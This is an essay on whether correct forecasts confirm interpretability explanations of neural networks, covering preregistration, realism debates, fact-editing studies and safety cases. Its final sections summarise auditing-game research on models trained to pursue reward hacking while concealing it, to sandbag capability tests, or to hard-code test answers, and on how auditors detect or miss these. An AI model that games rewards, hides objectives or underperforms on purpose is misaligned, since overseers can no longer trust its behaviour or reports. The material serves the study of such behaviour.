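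The forecast could have failed in two ways. The heads might not have attended to "@@" outside code, which would have shown that they respond to context in a way the researchers hadn't understood. Or they might have attended to it without any effect on the new line, which would have cast doubt on their role in counting. But the explanation of line-breaking alone did not single out "@@". Gurnee and colleagues had already seen the heads attend to it in code, so only the effect in prose was new.

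To test whether any odd pair of characters would have done the same, they inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same positions, half of which repeated a single character. Most moderately lowered the probability of a new line but left it as the model's top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these, such as ">>", looked like code or separators. Sequences that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

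Gurnee and colleagues tested the 180 sequences to learn how specific the "@@" result was, and found the link with code by looking at which sequences had the largest effects. They do not present these patterns as forecasts. The sweep still makes the original success more impressive, because if most of the sequences had disrupted the new line, the "@@" forecast would probably have succeeded whatever the heads were doing. We would also expect the correlation between distraction and disruption if the explanation were right, but other explanations could account for it. For example, code-like characters might distract these heads and separately make the model less likely to treat the text as fixed-width prose.

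The same paper contains a forecast about the inside of the network. After finding one head that detects the approaching end of a line, the researchers predicted that there must be others, because a single head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17 and so could not distinguish these cases alone. They found several heads, each most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line. This finding is evidence about the mechanism itself rather than mainly about its effects, as the "@@" result is.

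### The board inside Othello-GPT

An older forecast came from the linear representation hypothesis, a general idea about networks, rather than from a particular circuit. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations with a nonlinear probe, but linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty did much worse, which seemed to count against the hypothesis.

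Neel Nanda still expected the model to represent the board linearly, and in 2023 he found that it does. The model represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black piece's label changes every turn, so a linear probe for "black" can't identify it consistently.

Nanda's expectation was right, but it would have been hard to refute because it didn't specify the labels. If "mine" and "theirs" had also failed, he could have tried other labels. He then ran a riskier test by changing the model's activations along the directions he had found. The model's choice of legal moves changed to match the altered board.

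### Perfect records by luck

Readers of these studies can't tell how many other forecasts the researchers considered or tried, so some perfect records may be due to luck. Suppose researchers make three forecasts from each of 200 false hypotheses, and each forecast has two equally likely outcomes. The chance that all three forecasts from a hypothesis succeed is 1/8, so about 25 of the 200 hypotheses would have perfect records by chance.

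Suppose there are also ten true hypotheses, whose forecasts all succeed, and that journals publish only hypotheses with perfect records. A reader will then see 35 hypotheses, of which 25 are false. If she gave each hypothesis an even chance before the tests, the three successes would make her 89% confident in it, but she should be only 29% confident, because just 10 of the 35 are true.

The 175 unpublished failures don't change how strongly three successes support any one hypothesis, since each success still doubles the odds in its favor. But she would have learned from them that only about one in 20 of the hypotheses tested was true. Publishing failures therefore helps readers judge the successes, even those of other research teams.

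Harder tests also reduce the problem. With ten two-way forecasts per hypothesis instead of three, we would expect only 0.2 of the 200 false hypotheses to pass. A single detailed forecast can have the same effect. Few false theories would imply that ungrokking curves for different strengths of weight decay lie almost on top of each other, so that success is unlikely to be one of the 25 expected by chance.

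### Forty-two registered predictions

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) published their failures along with their successes. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions, measures and pass marks before seeing the data. They trained small language models (11.5 million parameters) and tracked whether each had learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". One model trained on ordinary web text did this correctly on 94% of test items by step 925, but its score was near zero by step 3,500, with no change to the training data. Models trained on a collection of simple children's stories kept the rule.

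In their explanation, the rule competes with a general preference for "he" and survives only if the training text supports it often enough. They recorded 42 predictions about this and related matters.

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot on the amount of data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which rules survive in which text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public models from other developers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
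| How much support a rule needs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Internal measures of the rule | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **12** | **8** |

They also named seven results in advance that would each refute one of their claims, and two of these occurred.

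The clearest successes came from editing the stories. When Li and Sreedhar changed every "she" that supported the rule to "he", the rule disappeared in all three models. They then made a similar edit for the choice between "a" and "an", replacing more and more of the "an"s. Average accuracy fell from 96% through 67%, 49%, 29% and 13% to zero, while unrelated grammar stayed intact. They had correctly predicted the steady decline but were wrong about where it would start. They expected the rule to survive when supporting and opposing examples were about equally common, but it didn't reach their pass mark in any of the three models.

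The failed predictions were often more informative than the successful ones. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that adding sentences in which girls' names are followed by "she" would restore the rule in models trained on web text. They tried up to three times the density of supporting sentences found in the stories, but no model recovered the rule. They then registered a second attempt that concentrated the added sentences early in training. That also failed, although one model scored perfectly until the extra sentences stopped. These wrong forecasts revealed an asymmetry between destroying a rule and restoring it, which became one of the paper's main findings.

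Their theory of how much support a rule needs also failed. They had predicted that the two rules that collapse on web text, both about gender, would have the lowest ratios of supporting to opposing examples, but two rules that survived had lower ratios. They then found that their counting program had missed the girls' names in the web text because the model splits those names into several tokens. A simpler count gave the gender rules ratios of 0.46 and 0.50, the only ones below 1 in either collection of text.

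This new count fits the theory very well. A researcher without a preregistration might have corrected the program and reported a successful prediction. Li and Sreedhar reported two failures and treated the new count as an after-the-fact fit. They have registered a test of the new count on 18 further models, which they had trained but not examined when they published.

The unscoreable predictions are those for which a check set in advance failed. For example, changing about 65% of the supporting pronouns destroyed the rule in all three models, as predicted, but it also damaged unrelated grammar in two of them, so the result didn't count as a success.

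The totals are a poor measure of how good the theory is. Two of the 22 successes were predictions that a particular attempt at restoration would fail because the dose was tiny or came too late, but every attempt failed, whatever its dose or timing. Many of the predictions also concern the same few models, so they are not 42 independent tests. Most are about behavior or the model's overall preference for "she" over "he" rather than particular components. Li and Sreedhar found that in models that kept the rule, a single attention head in the last layer carried most of this preference, but they looked for such heads after seeing the registered results and label that analysis exploratory.

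### What preregistration fixes

A complete ledger removes two of the problems in the earlier cases. Readers can see how many predictions failed, and they know that the researchers didn't choose the measure after seeing which one gave the best result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that both problems are especially serious for experiments on language models, because runs are so cheap that researchers can easily try many versions and report only one. Vaccaro was responding to researchers who saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can repeat it.

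Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have found apparently consistent anchoring in three models by choosing the right versions.

Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, since it lets others reproduce the final analysis but doesn't reveal the ones that the researcher abandoned.

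Researchers can also abuse preregistration by running the experiment privately and then registering the version that worked. Vaccaro's proposed form asks them to disclose their pilot tests, which makes this riskier but doesn't prevent it. Li and Sreedhar kept their preregistration in their own code repository, which they released, whereas Vaccaro recommends a public registry. An outside registry provides better evidence of dates and makes it harder to hide an entire failed study, as long as the entry becomes public whatever the result.

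Some critics doubt that preregistration achieves even its main purpose of helping readers judge how severe a test was. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, accepts that it may do this for severity in Mayo's sense, but denies that it does so for severity in Popper's. For Mayo, severity depends on how often the researcher's whole procedure would pass a false hypothesis, which depends on what else the researcher would have tried. For Popper, it depends on whether we would have expected the result without the theory, which readers can judge from the theory and their background knowledge. For example, readers could tell without a registry that Fresnel's theory had a surprising implication, a bright spot in the middle of a shadow.

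Rubin also argues that preregistration stops helping with severity in Mayo's sense once researchers may deviate from their plans. Interpretability researchers often have good reasons to deviate, because their tools are so new. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, preregistered most of a study of whether language models compute intermediate results that they don't write down. Merin first tried one of the planned tests for such results just before a model wrote a result out, when the model must already have computed it, and the test missed it.

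Merin replaced the test and set the new test's pass mark using 420 simulated datasets that contained no computed result. The new test then succeeded in two fresh trials and gave no false alarms on another 420 simulated datasets. But Merin had replaced one of the models planned for those trials after learning that its accuracy was 78%, below the required 80%.

Rubin's objection applies here, since readers can no longer use the original plan to work out how often the whole process, including the replacements, would lead to a false conclusion. But they can still estimate how often the new test gives false alarms, because Merin specified it before the fresh trials. They also know about the failed test, which researchers without a registered plan might never have reported. Rubin seems right that a plan with deviations can't guarantee a severe test, but readers are still better off knowing about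 the deviations.

A plan can contain an easy forecast or a faulty measure, such as Li and Sreedhar's counting program, even if researchers follow it exactly. The date of a forecast also doesn't show that the forecast depended on the proposed mechanism. Someone who had only noticed that code symbols cause Claude 3.5 Haiku to make mistakes could have registered the "@@" forecast and been right without knowing that the model counts characters.

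## Correct forecasts from wrong or incomplete mechanisms

A correct forecast may confirm the researcher's proposed mechanism, or it may only show that she found a reliable sign of the behavior. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about science as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, realists recommend believing what our best theories describe, including things that nobody can observe. Instrumentalists think science aims only to predict what we can observe, so a theory can succeed whether or not the unobservable things it describes exist.

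A realist about Ines's hypothesis believes that one head tags words and another reads the tags. An instrumentalist uses the hypothesis to forecast what the model will write and doesn't mind if other components produce that text. The two would disagree about what job each component does, and although both can read every activation, the activations aren't labeled with those jobs.

### The no-miracles argument

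The best-known argument for scientific realism is that it would be a miracle if false theories made so many correct predictions. Many realists count only novel successes. *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment* (Alai, 2021) explains why precise successes matter most. The less probable a result is, the fewer theories imply it, so a scientist who has chosen a false theory is very unlikely to have chosen one that implies it. For example, quantum electrodynamics predicted the strength of the electron's magnetism to within about one part in 20 million. Alai cites an estimate that a false theory would have a 5 in 100 million chance of coming so close.

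The discovery of Neptune is an awkward case for this argument. Uranus had strayed from its calculated path, and Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune less than a degree from Le Verrier's position. But Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, shows that both men had most of the planet's other properties badly wrong:

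| | Le Verrier | Adams | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the sun (Earth = 1) | 36.2 | 37.2 | 30.0 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 35.7 | 50 | about 17 |
| Eccentricity of the orbit (circle = 0) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Error in the predicted position | 0.9° | 2.5° | |

Both had started from the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun that astronomers now regard as little more than a coincidence. Some of their errors offset each other, because a heavier planet farther away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a closer, lighter one.

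Another of Lyons's examples is Johannes Kepler, who reached his laws of planetary motion partly by assuming that the sun is divine and pushes the planets around. Kepler correctly predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the sun in November 1631. Carman and Díez (2015) argue in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* that Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy made several successful novel predictions from hypotheses that later theories do not seem to have kept even approximately.

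### Which part of a theory a success supports

Some realists respond by believing only the parts of a theory that produced its novel successes. Lyons replies that the false assumptions in his examples helped produce those successes. Alai therefore sets a stricter condition, under which a success supports an assumption only if no weaker part of that assumption would have been enough to produce it. If Newton had claimed that a demigod inside each body attracts the demigods in all other bodies with a force that follows his law of gravitation, his theory would have made the same successful predictions. They would have supported only the law, because the law implies them without the demigods.

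Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that in 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimeters long. He predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar lived there, and naturalists found one four decades later. But he needed to assume only that something pollinates the orchid and that it has to reach the nectar, so on Alai's condition, finding the moth did little to confirm natural selection.

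Neptune's discovery likewise supports the claim that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus from roughly the predicted direction, but not Le Verrier's figures for its mass and orbit. This seems right, but it means the realist's claim is not much stronger than the forecast itself. Alai also accepts that scientists can't tell in advance which of their assumptions are essential.

Ines's forecast about random strings has the same limitation. Its success is good evidence that the model looks up the current word's previous appearance, but much weaker evidence that the two heads she named do this. To support her claim about the heads, she needs a forecast that would fail if other components did the lookup.

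### Reading a network's rule from its attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, take the instrumentalist side for neural networks. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false, using training strings that fit two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. For example, "(())" is true under both rules and "(()" is false under both, but "())(" is true only under the counting rule. Li and colleagues left strings like the last one out of training, then used 1,000 of them to test which rule each network had learned.

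The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of heads, weight decay, random starting weights and the order of the training data. All labeled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their labels for unfamiliar strings varied widely from network to network. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, while most two-layer networks tended toward it and three-layer networks varied the most. On unfamiliar strings, eighteen one-layer networks followed neither rule and labeled a string "true" whenever its first parenthesis was an opening one. This shortcut alone would mislabel too many familiar strings to reach 99% accuracy, so some other part of these networks must override it there. A researcher who studied these networks only on familiar strings could easily have missed the shortcut.

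Li and colleagues forecast a network's rule from how its heads attend to familiar strings at the point where the network gives its answer. Some heads separate the positions where more parentheses have been closed than opened from all other positions. In "())(", only the third position meets this condition. The researchers counted a head as tracking nesting if it separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

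Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a tracking head gave mostly nesting answers on the unfamiliar strings. The absence of a tracking head was less informative, since 32% of the networks that gave mostly nesting answers had none.

Li and colleagues then compared several ways of forecasting the rules of held-out networks. The scores below are AUCs for ranking nesting networks above the others, so guessing would score 0.5.

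| What the forecast used | Held-out networks chosen at random | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Only depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the forecaster had already seen networks trained with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best forecasts. Looking inside the network helped only when the settings were new. Even then, the forecaster didn't need the idea of nesting. The five statistics, which measure things like how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, gave slightly better forecasts than the tracking heads. Biderman and colleagues warn about this kind of success. They regard the ability to predict as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because someone can predict a property by fitting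 a curve to past training runs without knowing what drives it.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues next tested whether the tracking heads cause a network to follow the nesting rule. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking but in principle still lets a network check nesting another way.

The effect of the ablation depended on how the heads treated the unfamiliar strings. Some heads always attended to the positions where the string had closed too many parentheses. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads help to apply it. A more common type attended to those positions only if the string also ended on one, and otherwise attended to all the others. Every unfamiliar string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so none ended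 on such a position, and these heads attended to the others. Networks with this second type followed the nesting rule *more* after the ablation. The second type was about as good a sign of nesting as the first, even though it made networks follow the rule less. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average, gave the same pattern.

The reversal is a little less paradoxical than it sounds, because it appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings, whereas their forecasts relied on familiar ones. When they classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. One likely reason is that a quarter of the heads that seemed to be the common type on familiar strings switched type on unfamiliar ones and consistently attended to the positions with too many closing parentheses.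 The experiment still shows that a head can be a good sign that a network follows a rule while making the network worse at following it.

Ablation's effects on familiar strings also poorly predicted its effects on unfamiliar ones. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed many networks' answers to unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backups that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If so, an ablation that changes nothing on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter elsewhere.

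They repeated the study with 79 small language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. These rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't".

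Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that attend strongly to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences, and found at least one in 59 of the 79 models. Of those 59 models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. They made up 85% of all the models that did, so about 53 of the 79 followed the rule. Forecasting the main-clause rule for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time, and forecasting it only for models with such heads would have been right about 72% of the time, a modest improvement. Ablating the heads changed the models' preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule. Li and colleagues accordingly present the reversal in the parenthesis networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

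### Predicting which answers will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tried to predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be correct on five tasks: the Mary-and-John task, questions about whether a price falls within a range, factual recall, multiple-choice exams and following instructions. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways, such as adding typos or translating them, without changing what the model had to work out. These changes lowered the model's accuracy, for example from 98% to 71% on reworded Mary-and-John prompts.

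Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research had attributed to the model. In the price task, the model has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Huang and colleagues searched for the part of the activations that carries each of these intermediate results. They looked for a part that, when copied from one prompt into another, changes the answer as the algorithm implies. To judge a new answer, they copied the part they had found from the new prompt into several prompts that the model had already answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the algorithm implies, they predicted that the new answer was correct.

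They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained on the activations at the prompt's last token. Half of the answers in each test were wrong, and the scores are again AUCs. The table shows one change for each task.

| Task and change | Best confidence score | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
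| Mary and John, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following instructions, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. The advantage of causal features was much less clear on familiar prompts. The last-token probe scored 0.96 on ordinary price questions, slightly better than counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed. It had apparently relied on features that correlate with correct answers only in ordinary prompts.

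Some features in early layers had strong causal effects on the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these features easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

The two studies are compatible, partly because they predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a network has learned by comparing it with many others. In their networks, the same training process could produce both the attention pattern and the rule, so the pattern can help predict the rule even if it plays no part in applying it. Huang and colleagues predict which inputs a single network will handle correctly. Every input passes through the same weights, so success depends on whether the usual computation still works on that input. A feature that takes part in the computation is more likely to reveal a breakdown than one that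 only accompanied success on familiar prompts.

Huang and colleagues also have more information than Li and colleagues when they predict. Counterfactual simulation needs the model's activations on the new prompt and the answer it gave, so it can only be used after the model has answered. Li and colleagues forecast a network's behavior on unfamiliar strings without running it on any of them. The two results are compatible, since causal features can be better predictors overall even if some features without a supporting role also predict well.

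### A failed forecast about where to edit facts

A mechanism can also be a poor guide to interventions. Causal tracing uses activation patching to look for where a language model stores a fact. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". When researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time, and the layers that raise the probability most seem to carry the fact.

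Kevin Meng and colleagues used tracing results to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer. Their edits worked very well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores its facts. If the edits worked for that reason, they should succeed most often in the layers where tracing locates the fact being edited.

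Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

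ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, so there was little failure there for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in success. It was most clearly related to success on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which they trained the model to answer correctly despite noise added to the subject, but it still explained only about 3% of the variation there.

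The forecast could have failed even if causal tracing is right, because it also assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They conclude that tracing shows where information is carried, which is a different question from where to intervene. But if edits also work in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

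Later work has partly restored the link between tracing and successful editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words in any order. In both, tracing pointed to the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject. Editing the diffusion models also worked best at that token, in layers that partly overlapped with the traced ones. Tracing may therefore indicate roughly where to edit on average, even though Hase and colleagues couldn't use it to identify the best layer for a particular fact. Park and Jo still chose which layers to edit by trying them.

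Even when made in the right place, edits to longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models, though edits to one-token answers succeeded in both kinds of model. Park and Jo had optimized each edit for a completely blank answer, but a diffusion model fills in a longer answer step by step, so it has to work from partly completed answers. Including partly completed answers in the optimization fixed much of the problem.

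*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) may explain why the location of a fact matters so little. It reports that methods like ROME leave the original fact in the model but stop the model from retrieving it. A single mask that switches off a small part of the model reversed more than 70% of edits not used to design it. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. If an edit works by blocking retrieval, there is little reason to expect it to work best where the fact is stored.

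### Observing a sign and removing it

These studies involve two kinds of forecast. Some concern what an unaltered network will do with new inputs, and others concern what will happen when someone changes the network. In the notation that statisticians use for causes, a forecast from a tracking head relies on

P(nesting | head present)

while a claim that the head causes nesting is about how this quantity differs from it:

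P(nesting | do(remove head))

The "do" means that someone removes the head, rather than finding a network that never had one. Forecasts for these two cases can easily differ. Li and colleagues mention that people with red hair tend to respond differently to painkillers. A doctor could use hair color to forecast a patient's response, but dyeing the patient's hair wouldn't change that response.

Suppose 50 of 100 networks learn the nesting rule. A certain head appears in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the others, but has no effect on the answers. The head is still an excellent predictor of the rule, since 90% of the networks with it follow the rule and only 10% of those without it do. If someone removes the head from the 50 networks that have it, their answers stay the same, so 90% of them still follow the rule. But a reviewer who saw no head in one of these altered networks and relied on the old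 pattern would estimate only a 10% chance that it follows the rule.

The head worked as a sign of the rule because training tended to produce the two together. Removing the head breaks that connection without affecting the rule. Further training could also break it, especially if a developer trains a network until some sign of unwanted behavior disappears, because that training might remove the sign without removing the behavior.

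A successful forecast about an intervention is therefore more direct evidence for a causal claim. If Ines correctly forecasts that disabling her two heads will stop the model from continuing random strings, and that disabling other heads won't, that supports the part of her hypothesis that the original forecast left open. The weak correlation that Li and colleagues found is a reason to test this on random strings as well as prose. The result would show that the model depends on the heads for this behavior, but not that one of them writes tags for the other to read. She could test that by changing the tags and forecasting which word the second head will copy.

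Forecasts about new inputs can also support a causal claim if rival explanations imply different results. The support is stronger when researchers check the network's components as well as its output, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "@@". A reviewer who only wants to know how an unaltered network will behave may be able to rely on an indicator with no known causal role, provided that researchers have tested it on networks trained in a similar way. If someone edits the network or trains it further, the indicator needs to be tested again on networks altered in the same way.

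## How much weight each kind of evidence should carry in a safety argument

Developers have to decide whether an AI system is safe to release before they know how it will behave afterward. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries make such decisions with the help of a safety case, a structured argument about risk based on evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write something similar before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aircraft or reactors.

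Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent work unsupervised on its customers' servers overnight. Its safety case claims that the agent will ask for permission before deleting files that belong to someone else. The company's researchers support this claim with the mechanistic hypothesis that certain components track who owns each file, and that later components read this information and make the agent ask.

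To get from this hypothesis to the safety claim, the company has to show that the mechanism exists, that it causes the agent to ask, that it will work the same way in deployment, and that no other mechanism will override it. Different forecasts support different steps.

| Step | A forecast that would support it | What remains open if the forecast succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism exists | The same components will show the owner of kinds of file that the researchers never studied | Whether the agent uses this information |
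| It causes the behavior | Changing the owner in the activations from the user to a colleague will make the agent ask | Whether this holds in long, messy jobs |
| It works the same way in deployment | The same change will have the same effect six hours into a job on a copy of a customer's server | Conditions that the copy doesn't reproduce |
| Nothing overrides it | The agent will still ask when a deadline is close or another agent orders the deletion | Overrides that nobody thought to test |

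A simpler forecast is that the agent will ask before deleting a colleague's spreadsheet. That forecast would also come true if the agent were cautious about deleting anything, so a correct forecast hardly supports the ownership mechanism. It is still direct evidence for the safety claim, and a reviewer can count it as an ordinary behavioral test.

Even a real finding may not hold in deployment. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a model's activations on chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests. The feature did not generalize to ordinary web text in the same model.

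### From four successful forecasts to deployment

Suppose the reviewer gives the ownership mechanism a probability of 0.2 before any tests. If it is real, she expects each forecast to succeed with probability 0.95, which leaves some room for bugs and backup components. The researchers make four independent forecasts and all of them succeed. If the forecasts are as easy as the one about the spreadsheet, a false account might pass each of them 80% of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives

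P(real | four successes) = (0.2 × 0.95⁴) / (0.2 × 0.95⁴ + 0.8 × 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.33

If the forecasts are about the effects of changing the owner in the activations, a false account might pass each one only 20% of the time, and the same formula then gives 0.99.

The reviewer also thinks a real mechanism has a 0.7 chance of carrying over to deployment. The last column of the table multiplies by this number.

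| Evidence | Mechanism is real | Mechanism is real and operates in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Four results that the researchers would have fitted either way | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Four easy forecasts, all correct | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Four hard forecasts, three correct | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| One fitted result that a false account would match 1% of the time | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Four hard forecasts, all correct | 0.99 | 0.69 |

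A single fitted result from a severe test can therefore be much stronger evidence than four easy forecasts. If the researchers with one failed forecast had reported only their three successes, the reviewer would have put the probability at 0.96 instead of 0.63.

More forecasts of the same kind would barely help the company, because they can't raise the last column above 0.70. Forecasts made under conditions like those in deployment would help more. Suppose the company makes two, and each would succeed 95% of the time if the mechanism operates under those conditions and 20% of the time otherwise. If both succeed, the 0.69 rises to about 0.98.

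These figures all assume that no other mechanism overrides this one. If there is a 10% chance that one does, the 0.69 falls to about 0.63. The remaining 0.37 is the probability that this argument for the agent's safety fails. It is not the probability that the agent will delete someone's files without asking, since the agent might ask for a different reason.

### Blind tests of auditing methods

The probabilities in this example are invented. A real reviewer would want to base hers on how often similar methods had been right, which blind tests can help estimate. One such test is the auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and auditors try to find it without being told what it is.

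Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025 (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. But all four teams examined the same model, so the result doesn't imply that auditors would find three-quarters of hidden flaws.

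It is also hard to tell from the score how much interpretability contributed. Auditors can use white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, or black-box tools, which need only its inputs and outputs. Later auditors adopted a black-box technique first used in the game, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. When writing as the user, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide in its replies.

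In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors the harder task of telling sandbagging models from harmless decoys. Sandbagging models deliberately do badly on tests of ability. The auditors could not reliably tell the two apart. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also gave false alarms because the opposing team had trained odd habits into the decoys, such as overusing double negatives.

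Several other techniques looked promising after the game, when both teams worked together and knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that this success is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won. During the game, the auditors would have had to choose the right technique and settings in limited time and without that knowledge.

Sheshadri and colleagues made blind testing repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

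With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used another model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. White-box tools raised average success from 40% to 47% on one group of models that were relatively easy to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than about two points.

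The agent failed to use some of the good white-box evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems in this model, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

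Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested forecasts about behavior that nobody had planted. They used an AI agent to find odd responses to ordinary prompts and then edit the prompts to work out the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

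A second agent then had to forecast whether such edits would change the behavior, without running them. It could read the original transcript and, in some versions, use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its forecasts, although all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviors. The result held for two target models and for forecasting agents from three companies.

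Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to audit because narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. With natural behaviors, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and the auditor has to find how it leads to the behavior. One tool's plain-language descriptions of activations explicitly included this causal connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

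The forecasting agent was not allowed to intervene on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to forecast. The study therefore didn't test activation patching or circuit explanations. It is evidence against relying on activation readings alone to support claims about what caused a behavior.

### How laboratories use interpretability evidence

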